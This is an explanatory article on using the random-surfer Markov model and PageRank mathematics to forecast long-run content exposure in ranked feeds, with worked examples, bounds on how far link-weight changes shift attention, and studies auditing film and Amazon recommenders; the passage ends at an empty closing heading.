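# Forecasting long-run content exposure with the random surfer, and where its Markov assumptions fail in recommender systems

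## The random surfer and the long-run share of attention

The random surfer is a mathematical model of browsing in which an imaginary reader moves from item to item with fixed probabilities. It comes from web search, but it also applies to ranked feeds. When a platform changes its ranking, a publisher, a regulator or the platform's own safety staff may want to know which items people will see more of in a year. If they can write the new ranking as a table of the probabilities of moving from each item to every other item, a short calculation gives each item's long-run share of visits. The difference between the old and new shares forecasts which items will gain or lose attention.

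Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, introduced the model as the reasoning behind PageRank, which scores web pages using the links between them. The abstract of *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presents the score as a measure of "human interest and attention". The mathematics is not specific to web pages, and *PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) surveys its uses in biology, sport, road networks and recommendation.

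### States, transitions and the stationary distribution

The surfer is on one item at a time, and each item is a state of the model. The chance of going from item i to item j in one click is a transition probability, P_ij. The transition matrix P is the table of all these probabilities, with one row for each current item. Every row sums to one, because the surfer always goes somewhere. (Gleich and some others put the current item in the columns, so their formulas look transposed.)

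Visitors may be more likely to follow some links on a page than others. Langville and Meyer (2004), in *Deeper Inside PageRank*, describe a page whose usage logs show visitors following one link twice as often as the other, so the row for that page holds 2/3 and 1/3. In general, each link has a link weight, which measures how likely visitors are to follow it relative to the other links from the same item. Dividing that weight by the total for all links from the item gives the transition probability, so doubling every weight on a page leaves the probabilities unchanged.

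Two assumptions make the random surfer a time-homogeneous Markov chain. Under the Markov property, the next step depends only on the current state, so a surfer who reached an article from the front page has the same chances of going anywhere next as one who reached it from a hostile comment thread. Under time-homogeneity, these probabilities stay the same at every step.

Now imagine a large crowd of surfers, spread over the items in shares π = (π_1, π_2, …). Everyone clicks once, and the new shares are πP. If the shares come out as they went in, so that

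π = πP,

then each item gains as many visitors as it loses, and the crowd stays in balance for good. A π with this property, whose entries sum to one, is a stationary distribution. It counts visits. It would also measure time only if people stayed equally long on every item, which for a mix of headlines and hour-long videos they plainly do not.

A chain with finitely many states always has at least one stationary distribution, but it may have many. For example, if two groups of items have no links between them, any split of surfers between the groups can persist, and the split depends on where the surfers start. If a surfer can get from every item to every other in one or more clicks, the chain is irreducible and its stationary distribution π is unique. Each item's long-run share of the surfer's visits then equals its probability in π, wherever the surfer starts.

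If the chain is aperiodic as well as irreducible, the probability that the surfer is on a given item after n clicks also converges to that item's share in π as n grows. Aperiodic means that the possible lengths of a round trip from an item back to itself share no common factor greater than one. Irreducibility alone does not guarantee this convergence. If two pages link only to each other, each receives half of all visits in the long run, but a surfer who starts on the first page is certain to be there after every even number of clicks.

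### Four pages, by hand

Take four pages with six links of equal weight. Page 1 links to page 4; page 2 to pages 1 and 3; page 3 to pages 2 and 4; page 4 to page 2. The transition matrix is

| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reading down each column gives the visits that arrive at that page:

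- π_1 = ½π_2
- π_2 = ½π_3 + π_4
- π_3 = ½π_2
- π_4 = π_1 + ½π_3

Only proportions matter at first, so we can set π_2 = 4. Then π_1 and π_3 are both 2, and π_4 is 2 + 1 = 3. The second equation holds because 1 + 3 = 4. The four values add up to 11, so the long-run shares are 2/11, 4/11, 2/11 and 3/11.

Pages 2 and 4 have two incoming links each, but page 2 gets a third more visits because every visitor to the busy page 4 goes on to page 2. Page 4 gets all the visitors of the quieter page 1 and half of those of page 3. A count of incoming links would not show this difference. It is less clear how much this matters on the real web. Langville and Meyer cite one group that found such counts a good approximation to PageRank and another that found hardly any correlation.

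This chain meets both conditions. The surfer can reach every page from every other, and can return to page 2 in either two clicks (2→3→2) or three (2→1→4→2). But the chain settles slowly. A surfer who starts on page 1 has a 6 percent chance of being on page 2 after six clicks and a 43 percent chance after ten. After twenty clicks, its chances of being on each of the four pages are all within about four percentage points of their final values.

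### Teleportation, and why nobody need surf forever

Most real link structures include pages with no outgoing links, or groups of pages with links leading in but none leading out. In the long run the whole crowd ends up inside these groups, and every other page gets a share of zero. Page and Brin solved this with teleportation. At each step the surfer follows a link with probability α, the damping factor, and jumps to an item without using a link with probability 1 − α. A row of probabilities v describes where these jumps land. In the original model v was uniform over all pages. On a platform it would describe how people arrive from search, notifications or the home screen.

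With teleportation the balance condition becomes

π = απP + (1 − α)v.

Moving the first term to the left gives π(I − αP) = (1 − α)v, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

π = (1 − α)v(I − αP)^(-1).

For any α below one, the inverse exists, so there is exactly one solution for any P and any v. An item with no outgoing links must first be given a row, usually by letting the surfer jump from it at random. One can approximate the solution without inverting a large matrix by starting from v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the balance condition. Gleich proves that after k rounds the errors, summed over all items, are at most 2α^k. With α = 0.85, 33 rounds bring that total below 0.01, regardless of the number of items.

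The value α = 0.85 comes from Page and Brin. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the matching restart probability of 0.15 as arbitrary. Langville and Meyer note that a smaller α makes the calculation converge faster but reduces the influence of the actual links on the result. A forecast of attention should use whatever α fits the readers in question, and researchers have measured α from browsing records.

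A surfer who clicks forever sounds like a poor model of someone who looks at a few posts on the bus. But the same formula describes short sessions. Suppose that each session starts at an item drawn from v, and that after every visit the reader goes on with probability α and otherwise leaves. The chance that the session reaches a visit k clicks after the first is α^k, and if it does, the reader's position has the distribution vP^k. Adding up over all k gives the expected number of visits to each item in one session:

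v + αvP + α²vP² + … = v(I − αP)^(-1).

The expected length of a session is 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) visits. Dividing the expected number of visits to each page by this length gives π again. With α = 0.85, the average session is about 6.7 visits, including the first.

Was and Skibski (2020), in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, call the reader who stops instead of jumping the "busy random surfer", and note that a page's PageRank equals this surfer's expected number of visits to it, up to a constant factor. Counting visits is therefore also a way to compute the shares. The procedure in *Fast Distributed PageRank Computation* (2012) starts the same number of short walks from every page, lets each walk end at random, and divides the visits to a page by the visits to all pages. The formula describes the total over many sessions, and a single session may look nothing like that total.

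The starting items matter a good deal in short sessions. The table shows each page's percentage of visits in the four-page example, first without teleportation and then with α = 0.85 and two choices of v.

| Page | No teleportation | Sessions start anywhere | All sessions start at page 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.1 |

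Starting surfers on pages chosen uniformly at random barely changes the original shares. But if everyone arrives at page 1, that page gets more than twice the visits of page 3, although the two pages have equivalent links. A forecast based on the correct links can therefore still be wrong if it makes the wrong assumption about where people arrive.

In the session view, the long-run shares should show up in the first day's traffic, given enough sessions, and they will be the same a year later if P and v are. A fixed-weight forecast is the stationary distribution computed after a ranking change, assuming that the new weights never change again.

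### From links to ranked feeds

A large social platform automatically builds a list of items for each user and orders it by engagement-driven reranking, which means sorting candidate items by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies or similar actions. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the usual steps. LinkedIn's system retrieves candidate posts from several sources, and a model predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions, such as dwelling on the post past a set time, liking, commenting or sharing. The system combines these predictions into a weighted score for each post, ranks the posts by score, and adjusts the result with business rules. X also ranks its For You feed by a weighted combination of predicted engagements. It published an earlier formula of this type when it was still Twitter, the first such disclosure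 by a major social media platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The choice of weights can change the order. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply 10. A post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.20, and ranks below a post with chances of 5 and 2 percent, which scores 0.25. If the weight of a like rises to 3, the scores become 0.40 and 0.35, and the first post ranks higher. The order in turn affects engagement, since users engage more with posts near the top, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) found for likes and reposts in a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky.

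Changing those engagement weights changes the chances of moving from one item to the next, and so changes P. Exposure here can mean how often the platform shows an item, which the score determines, or how often people visit it, which π measures.

### What the forecast assumes

The calculation is exact given P, v and α, but whether it predicts actual exposure depends on four assumptions about people and platforms.

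- Readers and rankings have no memory. In practice a reader who has just watched three videos on one subject may want a fourth, or may be sick of it. The platform keeps track too: the data that X gathers about a user before ranking include the posts it has already served to that user. A modeller can put the last few items into the state, but with a thousand items there are already a million ordered pairs.

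- The link weights stay fixed after the change. LinkedIn's ranking model, by contrast, trains on new feed data every day, so this week's clicks help to set next week's order. That is a feedback loop: recommendations affect choices, and the recorded choices affect later recommendations.

- Preferences and items stay fixed as well. Preference drift, a change over time in what a user would choose from the same list, alters P even if the platform leaves its ranking alone. New items add rows and columns to the table, and on a news feed most of what people will read in a year does not exist yet.

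- There is one kind of user. A forecaster usually has a pooled chain, a single transition matrix estimated from the combined clicks of many different users. If cyclists and gardeners follow different links from the same page, the pooled row for that page describes neither group, and the long-run shares of the pooled chain are not in general the average of the two groups' own shares.

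## How a change in link weights shifts attention

Suppose the owner of the four-page site makes the link from page 2 to page 1 more prominent, which doubles its weight, and leaves every other link alone. The probability that a surfer on page 2 goes to page 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability of going to page 3 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The site and this change both come from *Assessing the Navigational Effects of Click Biases and Link Insertion on the Web* (Geigl, Lerman and colleagues, 2016), which uses them to explain how site owners can steer visitors.

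Without teleportation, the balance equations for pages 1 and 3 become π_1 = ⅔π_2 and π_3 = ⅓π_2, and the other two don't change. Setting π_2 = 6 gives values of 4, 6, 2 and 5, which add up to 17.

| Page | Share before | Share after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/11 (18.2%) | 4/17 (23.5%) | +5.3 |
| 2 | 4/11 (36.4%) | 6/17 (35.3%) | −1.1 |
| 3 | 2/11 (18.2%) | 2/17 (11.8%) | −6.4 |
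| 4 | 3/11 (27.3%) | 5/17 (29.4%) | +2.1 |

Doubling the link's weight raises page 1's share by only 29 percent, mainly because the probability of following the link rises by only a third. Page 4 also gains, although no link to it changed, because page 1 always leads there and page 3 does so only half the time. Page 2 loses a little because a surfer who leaves it for page 1 needs three clicks to get back, while one who leaves for page 3 needs two or three.

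### An exact formula for the change

These side effects follow from a formula that holds for any number of items. If α and v stay the same, the shares before and after the change satisfy

π = απP + (1 − α)v and π′ = απ′P′ + (1 − α)v.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes v. Adding and subtracting απ′P on the right-hand side then gives

π′ − π = απ′(P′ − P) + α(π′ − π)P.

Now move the last term to the left and multiply by the inverse of I − αP:

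π′ − π = απ′(P′ − P)(I − αP)^(-1).

*Mathematical Properties and Analysis of Google's PageRank*, by Ipsen and Wills, gives the formula in this form. The matrix P′ − P holds the change in every transition probability. Its rows are zero except for items whose outgoing links changed, and each row adds up to zero because a promoted link takes its extra clicks from the other links on the same item. Multiplying by απ′ weights each row by how often surfers follow a link from that item under the new ranking. The inverse matrix accounts for where the diverted surfers go during the rest of the session. Its entry for items j and k is the expected number of visits to k in a session that starts at j. So an item gains when the promoted links lead to it, directly or later in the session, more often than the demoted ones.

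Without teleportation α is one, and I − P has no inverse. Chien, Dwork and colleagues (2004), in *Link Evolution*, use a version for this case, which they credit to Schweitzer:

π′ − π = π′(P′ − P)Z, with Z = (I − P + B)^(-1),

where every row of B is π. The matrix Z compares starting points by how many extra visits each one brings to an item, over and above the item's usual rate.

Following a surfer through the four pages gives the relevant entries. Page 2 gets 6/17 of all visits after the change, and a sixth of its visitors now go to page 1 instead of page 3, so the change diverts 1/17 of all clicks. A surfer on page 1 always visits page 4 before returning to page 2, while a surfer on page 3 does so half the time, so each diverted click brings page 4 an extra half-visit. But the route through page 1 takes half a click longer on average, and page 4 would normally receive 3/22 of a visit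 in that time. The net gain is 1/2 − 3/22 = 4/11 of a visit per diverted click. Page 4's share of all visits therefore rises by 4/11 × 1/17 = 4/187, or 2.1 percentage points, which matches the table.

The exact formula has the new shares π′ on both sides, so it explains a change more easily than it computes one. If only one item i changes its links, de Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks*, give a version that needs only the original chain. Write d_j for the change in the probability of going from i to j. Let h_j be the expected number of visits to some group of items in a session that starts at j, and n_j the expected number of visits to i itself in such a session. The group's total share then changes by

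απ_i · Σ d_j h_j / (1 − α Σ d_j n_j).

The denominator accounts for any change in i's own popularity. It is always positive, so the group gains exactly when Σ d_j h_j is positive. If the links of many items change at once, it is simpler to solve for the stationary distributions before and after the change and subtract.

### Which items gain from a new link

Chien and colleagues proved that if one item sends a larger fraction of its visitors to item j, without sending a larger fraction to any other item, j's share of visits rises. The result needed a proof because changes to a network can backfire, as when adding a road slows down everyone's journey (Braess's paradox). They also proved that j cannot fall in the order of popularity, because any item that had a smaller share than j still does afterwards. No starting point yields more visits to j than j itself, so sending a surfer directly to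 j always gives j more visits than sending the surfer elsewhere.

The proof covers changes that promote a single link on a single item. A new ranking usually promotes many links, and an item that gains from one of them may lose more from another.

The item that carries the new link has no such guarantee. Ipsen and Wills give an example with three pages, in which page 1 links to page 2, and pages 2 and 3 link to each other. With α = 0.85 and surfers starting anywhere, page 3 has 46 percent of visits. If page 3 adds a link to page 1, its share drops to 39 percent, because surfers following links from page 3 used to go to page 2 and straight back, and half of them now go through page 1 first.

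A link can also have the opposite effect, by keeping surfers nearby. *PageRank for evolving link structures* (Engström and Silvestrov, 2018) calculates the visits for a line of five pages in which each links to the next and the last has no links. If one session starts on each page and α is 0.85, the last page gets 3.7 visits in total. Adding a link from the last page back to the fourth raises this to 13.4, because sessions that used to end on the last page now go back and forth between the two.

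De Kerchove and colleagues study the total share of visits that go to a group of pages, such as a website. A page in the group never lowers this total by adding a link to a page with an h_j at least as high as its own. It also never lowers the total by removing its link to the page with the lowest h_j among those it links to. Removing a link to any other page can lower the total, even if that page has a lower h_j than the page linking to it. In one of their examples, three pages together hold 19.9 percent of visits. Page 1 has the highest h_j, 2.63, and links to page 2 with 2.30 and page 3 with 1.53. Removing the link to page 3 raises the total to 22 percent, while removing the link to page 2 lowers it to 17.9 percent.

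A page farther from the target can be a better source for a link than a closer one. In one network, a page that links directly to the target brings it 3.49 visits per session, and a page two clicks away brings it 3.52. Half of the closer page's visitors leave for a distant part of the network, while most of the other page's visitors pass through pages that keep them near the target.

Even a new link into the group can reduce its total. Suppose pages 1 and 2 each link to themselves and to each other. Page 2 also links to an outside page, which links only to page 1. With α = 0.85, the pair receives 84.8 percent of visits. If the outside page adds a link to page 2, the pair's total falls to 83.2 percent, because half the visitors who follow a link back now land on page 2, the only one of the two that links outside the pair. Page 2's own share rises, as Chien and colleagues proved it must. A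 platform that promotes one item from a category can therefore reduce the category's total visits even as visits to that item increase.

### How far a change can spread

The exact formula also gives an upper limit on the total change in attention. Each row of (I − αP)^(-1) adds up to 1/(1 − α), the average length of a session, so multiplying by this matrix increases the sum of absolute values by at most that factor. The absolute changes in one row of P′ − P add up to at most 2, reaching 2 when every click from the item goes somewhere new. The total change is therefore at most 2α/(1 − α) times the new share of attention held by the items whose outgoing links changed.

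A forecaster would rather use the original share, which is known before the change. The derivation works equally well with P and P′ exchanged, which puts π in place of π′ and gives

Σ_k |π′_k − π_k| ≤ (2α/(1 − α)) · (original share of the changed items).

*Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) states this bound, which extends an earlier result by Ng and colleagues. With α = 0.85, the factor is 11.3, so if the changed items received 1 percent of visits before the change, the total absolute change is at most about 0.113. This total counts each moved visit as both a loss and a gain, so at most 5.7 percent of visits can move to other items. In the worst case, a diverted surfer sees entirely different items for the rest of the session, which after any given visit averages α/(1 − α), or about 5.7 visits. Nielsen's *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank* starts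 from the related fact that each step of a surfer with teleportation reduces the difference between two crowds to at most α times its previous size.

A new ranking for a whole platform changes the links from nearly every item. The bound is then 11.3, which is useless, since the total absolute change can never exceed 2. But the same derivation gives a better limit if the ranking diverts only some of the clicks. Let s_i be the fraction of clicks from item i that now go elsewhere. The absolute changes in that row add up to 2s_i, so

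Σ_k |π′_k − π_k| ≤ (2α/(1 − α)) · Σ_i π_i s_i.

A ranking that diverts 1 percent of clicks across the whole platform therefore has the same limit, 0.113, as one that completely rewires items that receive 1 percent of visits.

Real changes may be much smaller than this limit. In the four-page example with α = 0.85 and uniform starting points, the limit is 0.66 and the actual total is 0.12. Chien and colleagues measured the change on the real web, using two crawls from May and November 2000. Their portion of the first crawl had more than 61 million pages and 259 million links between sites. Over 17 million links changed in the six months, and the PageRank values changed by a total of 0.12. They also approximated the new values by recalculating only the neighbourhood of the changed links and treating the rest of the web as a single page. The error was about 0.00006, so most of the effect of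 a changed link evidently stayed near it.

A small total shift in attention can still matter a great deal to a single publisher. An item with 0.01 percent of visits could lose all of them without visibly changing the total. De Kerchove and colleagues similarly note that small changes to links can dramatically reorder the pages in a search engine, where order matters more than scores.

Errors in α and v also affect the forecast, and Ipsen and Wills give limits for both. The total change in the shares is at most 2/(1 − α) times the change in α, a factor of about 13 at α = 0.85. So if a forecaster uses 0.85 when the right value is 0.80, the shares could be off by up to 0.67 in total. A change in v never causes a larger change in the shares, so if 1 percent of sessions start somewhere else, at most 1 percent of visits move.

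The bounds that contain 1 − α all depend on surfers regularly restarting. Without restarts, changing the link weights on one rarely visited page can redirect much of the traffic. Como and Fagnani (2013), in *Robustness of large-scale stochastic matrices to localized perturbations*, describe two equal groups of pages connected only through a single middle page. With 1,000 pages in each group, the middle page gets about 0.1 percent of visits, and each group gets about half. If the middle page sends three quarters of its visitors to one group instead of half, that group gets about three quarters of all visits in the long run, because surfers can change groups only through that page. With α = 0.85, the same change has a total effect below 0.003, because most sessions end long before the surfer reaches the middle page.

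Como and Fagnani also derive a general limit that does not need teleportation. It depends on three quantities:

- the mixing time, which is the number of clicks it takes until a surfer's starting point has little influence on where the surfer is;
- the expected number of clicks before a surfer from outside the changed items reaches one of them, taking the least favourable starting point;
- how readily surfers leave the changed items under the new weights.

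The shares can change only slightly if surfers forget where they started long before they reach a changed item, and do not get stuck there. In the two-group network, surfers take very long to forget which side they came from, so the bound correctly rules nothing out. For ordinary PageRank, the bound from Bianchini and colleagues is much tighter than Como and Fagnani's, which rules nothing out at α = 0.85 when the changed items receive 1 percent of visits.

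### Promoted links and new links on three websites

These formulas don't show how much attention a site owner could shift with changes of a plausible size. Geigl and colleagues computed the effects of such changes on models of three websites: Wikipedia for Schools (4,051 pages and 111,795 links) and the media libraries of two broadcasters, ORF TVthek (9,799 pages and 301,844 links) and Das Erste Mediathek (70,063 pages and 3.4 million links). They crawled each site from its main page and kept the largest set of pages that forms an irreducible chain, which made teleportation unnecessary.

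The study changes the link weights only in a model, recomputes the stationary distribution, and reports the difference, so no visitors used the modified sites. The case for using the random surfer in place of visitors rests partly on an earlier paper, by some of the same authors, that compared the random surfer with click data from an online encyclopedia.

For each site they drew random sets of target pages whose visits they wanted to increase. The sets ranged from 1 to 20 percent of all pages, with 100 sets of each size, and the authors compared two ways to promote them:

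- **Click bias** multiplies the weight of every existing link to a target by a factor b. In practice this could mean moving the link up the page or highlighting it.
- **Link insertion** adds new links of weight one to all the targets from the most visited pages on the site. The total added weight is the same as for click bias.

On the four-page site, doubling the weight of the link from page 2 gave page 1 a share of 23.5 percent. A new link to page 1 from page 3 would give it 22.2 percent, and a new link from the busier page 4 would give it 29.4 percent. (The authors' own illustration describes the link from page 4 but prints the shares that belong to the link from page 3, so it wrongly shows click bias as the stronger method.)

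#### Rapid gains, then saturation

The experiments covered values of b up to 200. For target sets of 10 and 20 percent of pages, click bias raised their combined share of visits quickly at first. Beyond b = 35, that share levelled off at more than 80 percent on every site. Sets of 1 percent gained more slowly and levelled off at a lower share.

The four pages show why this happens. If the link from page 2 to page 1 has weight b, the pages' shares are in the proportions 2b : 2b + 2 : 2 : 2b + 1.

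| Weight of the link 2→1 | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 36.4% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 35.3% | 11.8% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 34.3% | 5.7% | 31.4% |
| 15 | 31.6% | 33.7% | 2.1% | 32.6% |
| 200 | 33.2% | 33.4% | 0.2% | 33.3% |

At b = 15 nearly everyone on page 2 already goes to page 1, so few clicks are left to divert. Page 1 can get at most a third of visits, because its visitors must go through pages 4 and 2 before they can return. On the real sites, too, visitors leave the target pages through their outgoing links, and the targets' final share of visits depends on how many of those links lead back to targets.

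With link insertion, the larger target sets on Wikipedia for Schools levelled off at a share of more than 90 percent of visits, and sets on Das Erste Mediathek at about 60 percent. On ORF TVthek the share was still increasing at b = 200. On all three sites, target sets with many outgoing links relative to incoming ones reached lower shares.

Geigl and colleagues acknowledge that values of b this large are unrealistic. They cite estimates that position bias, the tendency to choose items placed higher in a list regardless of their content, makes a link at most about 3.5 times as likely to attract a click. They treat 2 to 15 as the practical range and report detailed results for b = 5, which is already more than position alone could achieve by those estimates.

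#### Popular and obscure targets

At b = 5, the effect of click bias varied considerably between sets of the same size. The average standard deviation was 2.3 percentage points on Wikipedia for Schools, 6.8 on Das Erste Mediathek and 10.3 on ORF TVthek. One set with 10 percent of a site's pages reached almost twice the share that another set with 20 percent did. The authors attribute this to the smaller set including at least one already very popular page. Click bias multiplies the weight of existing links, so if an item's only links are on pages that almost nobody visits, making them five times as prominent brings in very few people.

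New links from popular pages expose obscure items to new visitors. The benefit depends on how concentrated attention already is. The most visited 1 percent of pages received about 40 percent of visits on Wikipedia for Schools and more than 85 percent on the two media libraries, so link insertion worked best on the media libraries. For sets of 1 percent of pages on Das Erste Mediathek, it produced four times the share that click bias did. For sets of 20 percent, the two methods gave similar results, and on Wikipedia for Schools click bias did better.

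The relative gains were larger. With link insertion, sets of 1 percent on Das Erste Mediathek multiplied their original share of visits by more than 100 on average, compared with less than 4 for sets of 20 percent. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a set that starts with a quarter of all visits can at most quadruple its share. With click bias, the relative gain never exceeded b. The sets with the largest relative gains did not end up with the most visits. Pages with few incoming and many outgoing links start with almost no visits, so they can multiply their share many times and still get few visits.

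The comparison also favours link insertion because the two methods add the same total weight but do not divert the same number of clicks. At b = 5, targeting 1 percent of the pages on Das Erste Mediathek means adding links to about 700 pages from each of roughly 200 of the site's most visited pages. A page with the site's average of 49 links would then send more than 90 percent of its visitors to the targets. Few editors would accept 700 new links on a popular page, and few readers would use them as the model assumes. The paper suggests that a site-wide banner could add thousands of links at once, but it also warns that unrelated links may confuse or annoy visitors. The factor of 100 is therefore a poor guide to what a real site could achieve. The safer conclusion is that an obscure item needs a link from a page people already visit.

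Geigl and colleagues also divided the added weight between the two methods. For sets of 1 percent, putting all of it into new links worked best. For sets of 10 percent with b at 5 or 15, the best mixture put 90 percent into existing links and 10 percent into new ones. For sets of 20 percent, an even split worked best at b = 2, and the best share for existing links rose towards 90 percent as b increased.

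#### Eight clicks

The shares were computed by spreading surfers evenly over all pages and moving them one click at a time. In every run, on every site, the shares stopped changing noticeably within 8 clicks. The paper concludes that the long-run shares can describe visitors who look at only a few pages.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on surfers starting evenly spread across the pages. Real visitors arrive mostly at particular pages, and many leave after one or two, which is an acknowledged limitation of the study. Its first results with teleportation were similar to those without it. A small change from one click to the next also doesn't prove that the shares are close to their final values. In Como and Fagnani's network with two groups of 1,000 pages, at most about one surfer in a thousand switches groups on any click, so an evenly spread crowd would seem to have settled almost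 at once, even though a quarter of all visits had yet to shift. The figure of 8 clicks also assumes fixed weights, but the weights change in a feed that learns from clicks.

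## Turning a ranked list into transition probabilities

The calculations so far started from known link weights, but a recommender only puts items on a screen in some order. A forecaster has to decide how much more likely people are to pick the first item than the fifth. Getting from the list to a transition matrix takes five steps:

1. Choose the states. On a shop or film site, the obvious choice is one state per product or film.
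2. For each state, record which items the recommender shows there, and in what order.
3. Give each recommended item a link weight that depends on its position.
4. Estimate how often people ignore the list and go elsewhere, which sets α, and where they go, which sets v.
5. Divide each weight by the total for its list, so that the row sums to one. Items that are not on the list get zero.

### The geometric rule for position bias

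A simple choice for the third step gives the item at position t the weight

w = p(1 − p)^(t − 1).

This rule describes a reader who starts at the top of the list, clicks each item with probability p, and otherwise moves on to the next. To click the third item, the reader must first pass over two others. The rule is a special case of the cascade model, in which a reader works down a list and stops at the first click. Here every item the reader reaches has the same chance of being clicked, so the rule describes only position bias.

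Take a page that recommends items A, B and C in that order, with p = 0.5. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. They add up to 0.875, because one reader in eight reaches the end of the list without clicking. Dividing by 0.875 gives the row of the transition matrix. If the recommender then swaps A and C, the row changes:

| Item | Position before | Probability before | Position after | Probability after |
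|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4/7 (57%) | 3 | 1/7 (14%) |
| B | 2 | 2/7 (29%) | 2 | 2/7 (29%) |
| C | 3 | 1/7 (14%) | 1 | 4/7 (57%) |

The swap diverts three sevenths of the clicks from this page. If the page has 1 percent of all visits and α is 0.85, the bound for diverted clicks implies that at most 2.4 percent of visits can move to other items.

These numbers depend heavily on p. At p = 0.2, the original list gives 41, 33 and 26 percent, and the swap diverts only 15 percent of clicks. As p approaches zero, position stops mattering, and at p = 1 everyone takes the top item. On a list of ten, p = 0.5 gives the first item 512 times the weight of the last, compared with the factor of at most about 3.5 that Geigl and colleagues cite. A ratio of 3.5 would require a p of about 0.13.

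The rule could also supply the chance of leaving the list without clicking, which is (1 − p)^n for n items. But p would then determine both how strongly readers prefer the top of the list and how often they use the list at all. At p = 0.5, 12.5 percent of readers would leave a list of three without clicking, but only 0.1 percent would leave a list of ten. Readers may strongly prefer the top item and still ignore most lists, so it is safer to normalise the weights and estimate α separately.

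### Auditing recommenders from outside

An outsider can carry out the first two steps by crawling a website to build a recommendation network, in which each item is a node with a link to every item recommended on its page. Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019), in *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, built such networks for three film sites. They started from one film and collected the recommendations on its page, then those on each recommended film's page, until no new films appeared. The networks had 172,582 films and 1.46 million links for IMDb, 24,016 films and 166,232 links for Netflix's DVD rental site, and 2,143 films and 40,663 links for Google Play.

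Their surfer either picked one of the recommended films with equal probability or jumped to any film on the site. They varied α from 0 to 1 and let each surfer visit 400 films. They also tried a surfer who always took the top recommendation. In the geometric rule, picking among the recommendations with equal probability corresponds to p close to 0, and always taking the top one corresponds to p = 1.

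The study measured the variety of genres that a surfer would see, which was lowest on Google Play. In a simulation of 1,100 surfers who started from ten popular films, exposure to genres was 11 percent more even on IMDb than on Google Play, and nearly 4 percent more even than on Netflix. Variety also depended on how the surfer was assumed to choose from the list. A surfer who always took the top film saw more variety than one who picked at random.

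Watching four hundred films at one a day would take more than a year, and the authors crawled the sites over about two weeks. They had no user logs, so they could not check whether real viewers took similar paths.

#### Amazon's own products

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, used the method to investigate complaints that Amazon favours its private-label products, which it sells under its own brands. They crawled the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. The pages had two types of list. Amazon based the "organic" list on what customers viewed in the same session, and labelled the other as sponsored. The authors built a separate network from each type, with the same products in both:

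| | Backpacks | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Organic links | 375,104 | 58,153 |
| Sponsored links | 576,349 | 54,377 |
| Private-label share of products | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Amazon showed seven recommendations at a time, and shoppers had to press a button to see the next seven. The geometric rule therefore applies to groups of seven, with p = 0.5 and equal weights within each group. An average backpack page had 35 organic recommendations, so each item in the first group gets 7.4 percent of the clicks and each item in the fifth gets 0.5 percent.

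The study set α, the probability that the surfer does not teleport, to 0.85. (The paper itself uses α for the probability of teleportation, 0.15.) Teleportation favoured products with many ratings because shoppers often arrive at popular products from a search. Exposure in this study means a product's share of the surfer's visits.

In the sponsored network for batteries, Amazon's brands received nearly 25 percent of visits, 160 percent more than in the organic network. For backpacks, their share was about 5.5 percent. But 76 percent of batteries and 68 percent of backpacks had at least 20 percent less exposure in the sponsored network than in the organic one.

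The size of the effect depended on α. The share of batteries that lost at least a fifth of their exposure was 83 percent when the surfer always followed recommendations and 68 percent when the surfer followed them half the time. Amazon's advantage would have looked much bigger from link counts alone. The average Amazon battery appeared on 46 pages in the organic network and 520 in the sponsored one, an elevenfold increase, but the modelled exposure of Amazon's brands rose only 2.6-fold. One reason is that arrivals by teleportation were the same in both networks.

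The 25 percent figure describes shoppers who follow only sponsored recommendations, but real pages mix the two types. Forecasting actual visits would require averaging the two rows for each product, weighted by how often shoppers use each list. Amazon could calculate those weights from its click records. Dash and colleagues note that clicks or viewing time would measure exposure better, but they did not compare their estimates with real traffic because outsiders cannot get the data.

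#### "Observed" exposure without observations

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) generated their own recommendations for *FaiRIR* by running two standard algorithms for finding related items on 10 million film ratings from MovieLens and 194,439 Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. They linked each item to its ten closest matches and ran a random surfer with α = 0.85. They call each item's share of visits its "observed exposure", but this is also a model estimate.

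In the Amazon data, a quarter of the products received three quarters of the visits. Exposure often had little to do with quality, as measured by average rating. A wireless charger rated 1.2 out of 5 got ten times the exposure its rating would justify, while a Samsung phone rated 4.8 got a seventh of what its rating would justify.

The paper then changes the algorithms to bring exposure closer to a chosen target. The most effective method limits how many lists each item can appear on. With targets proportional to ratings, this method raised the share of Amazon products within 20 percent of their target from 7 percent to 100 percent for one algorithm.

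To test whether the new lists were still useful, the researchers asked paid workers how likely they would be to recommend one film to a friend who liked another. The average answer for that algorithm's film recommendations fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.62 out of 5. This survey tested only relevance. The researchers could not check their exposure estimates against traffic, because they had generated the lists from old ratings and no site had used them.

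### Why a home feed is harder

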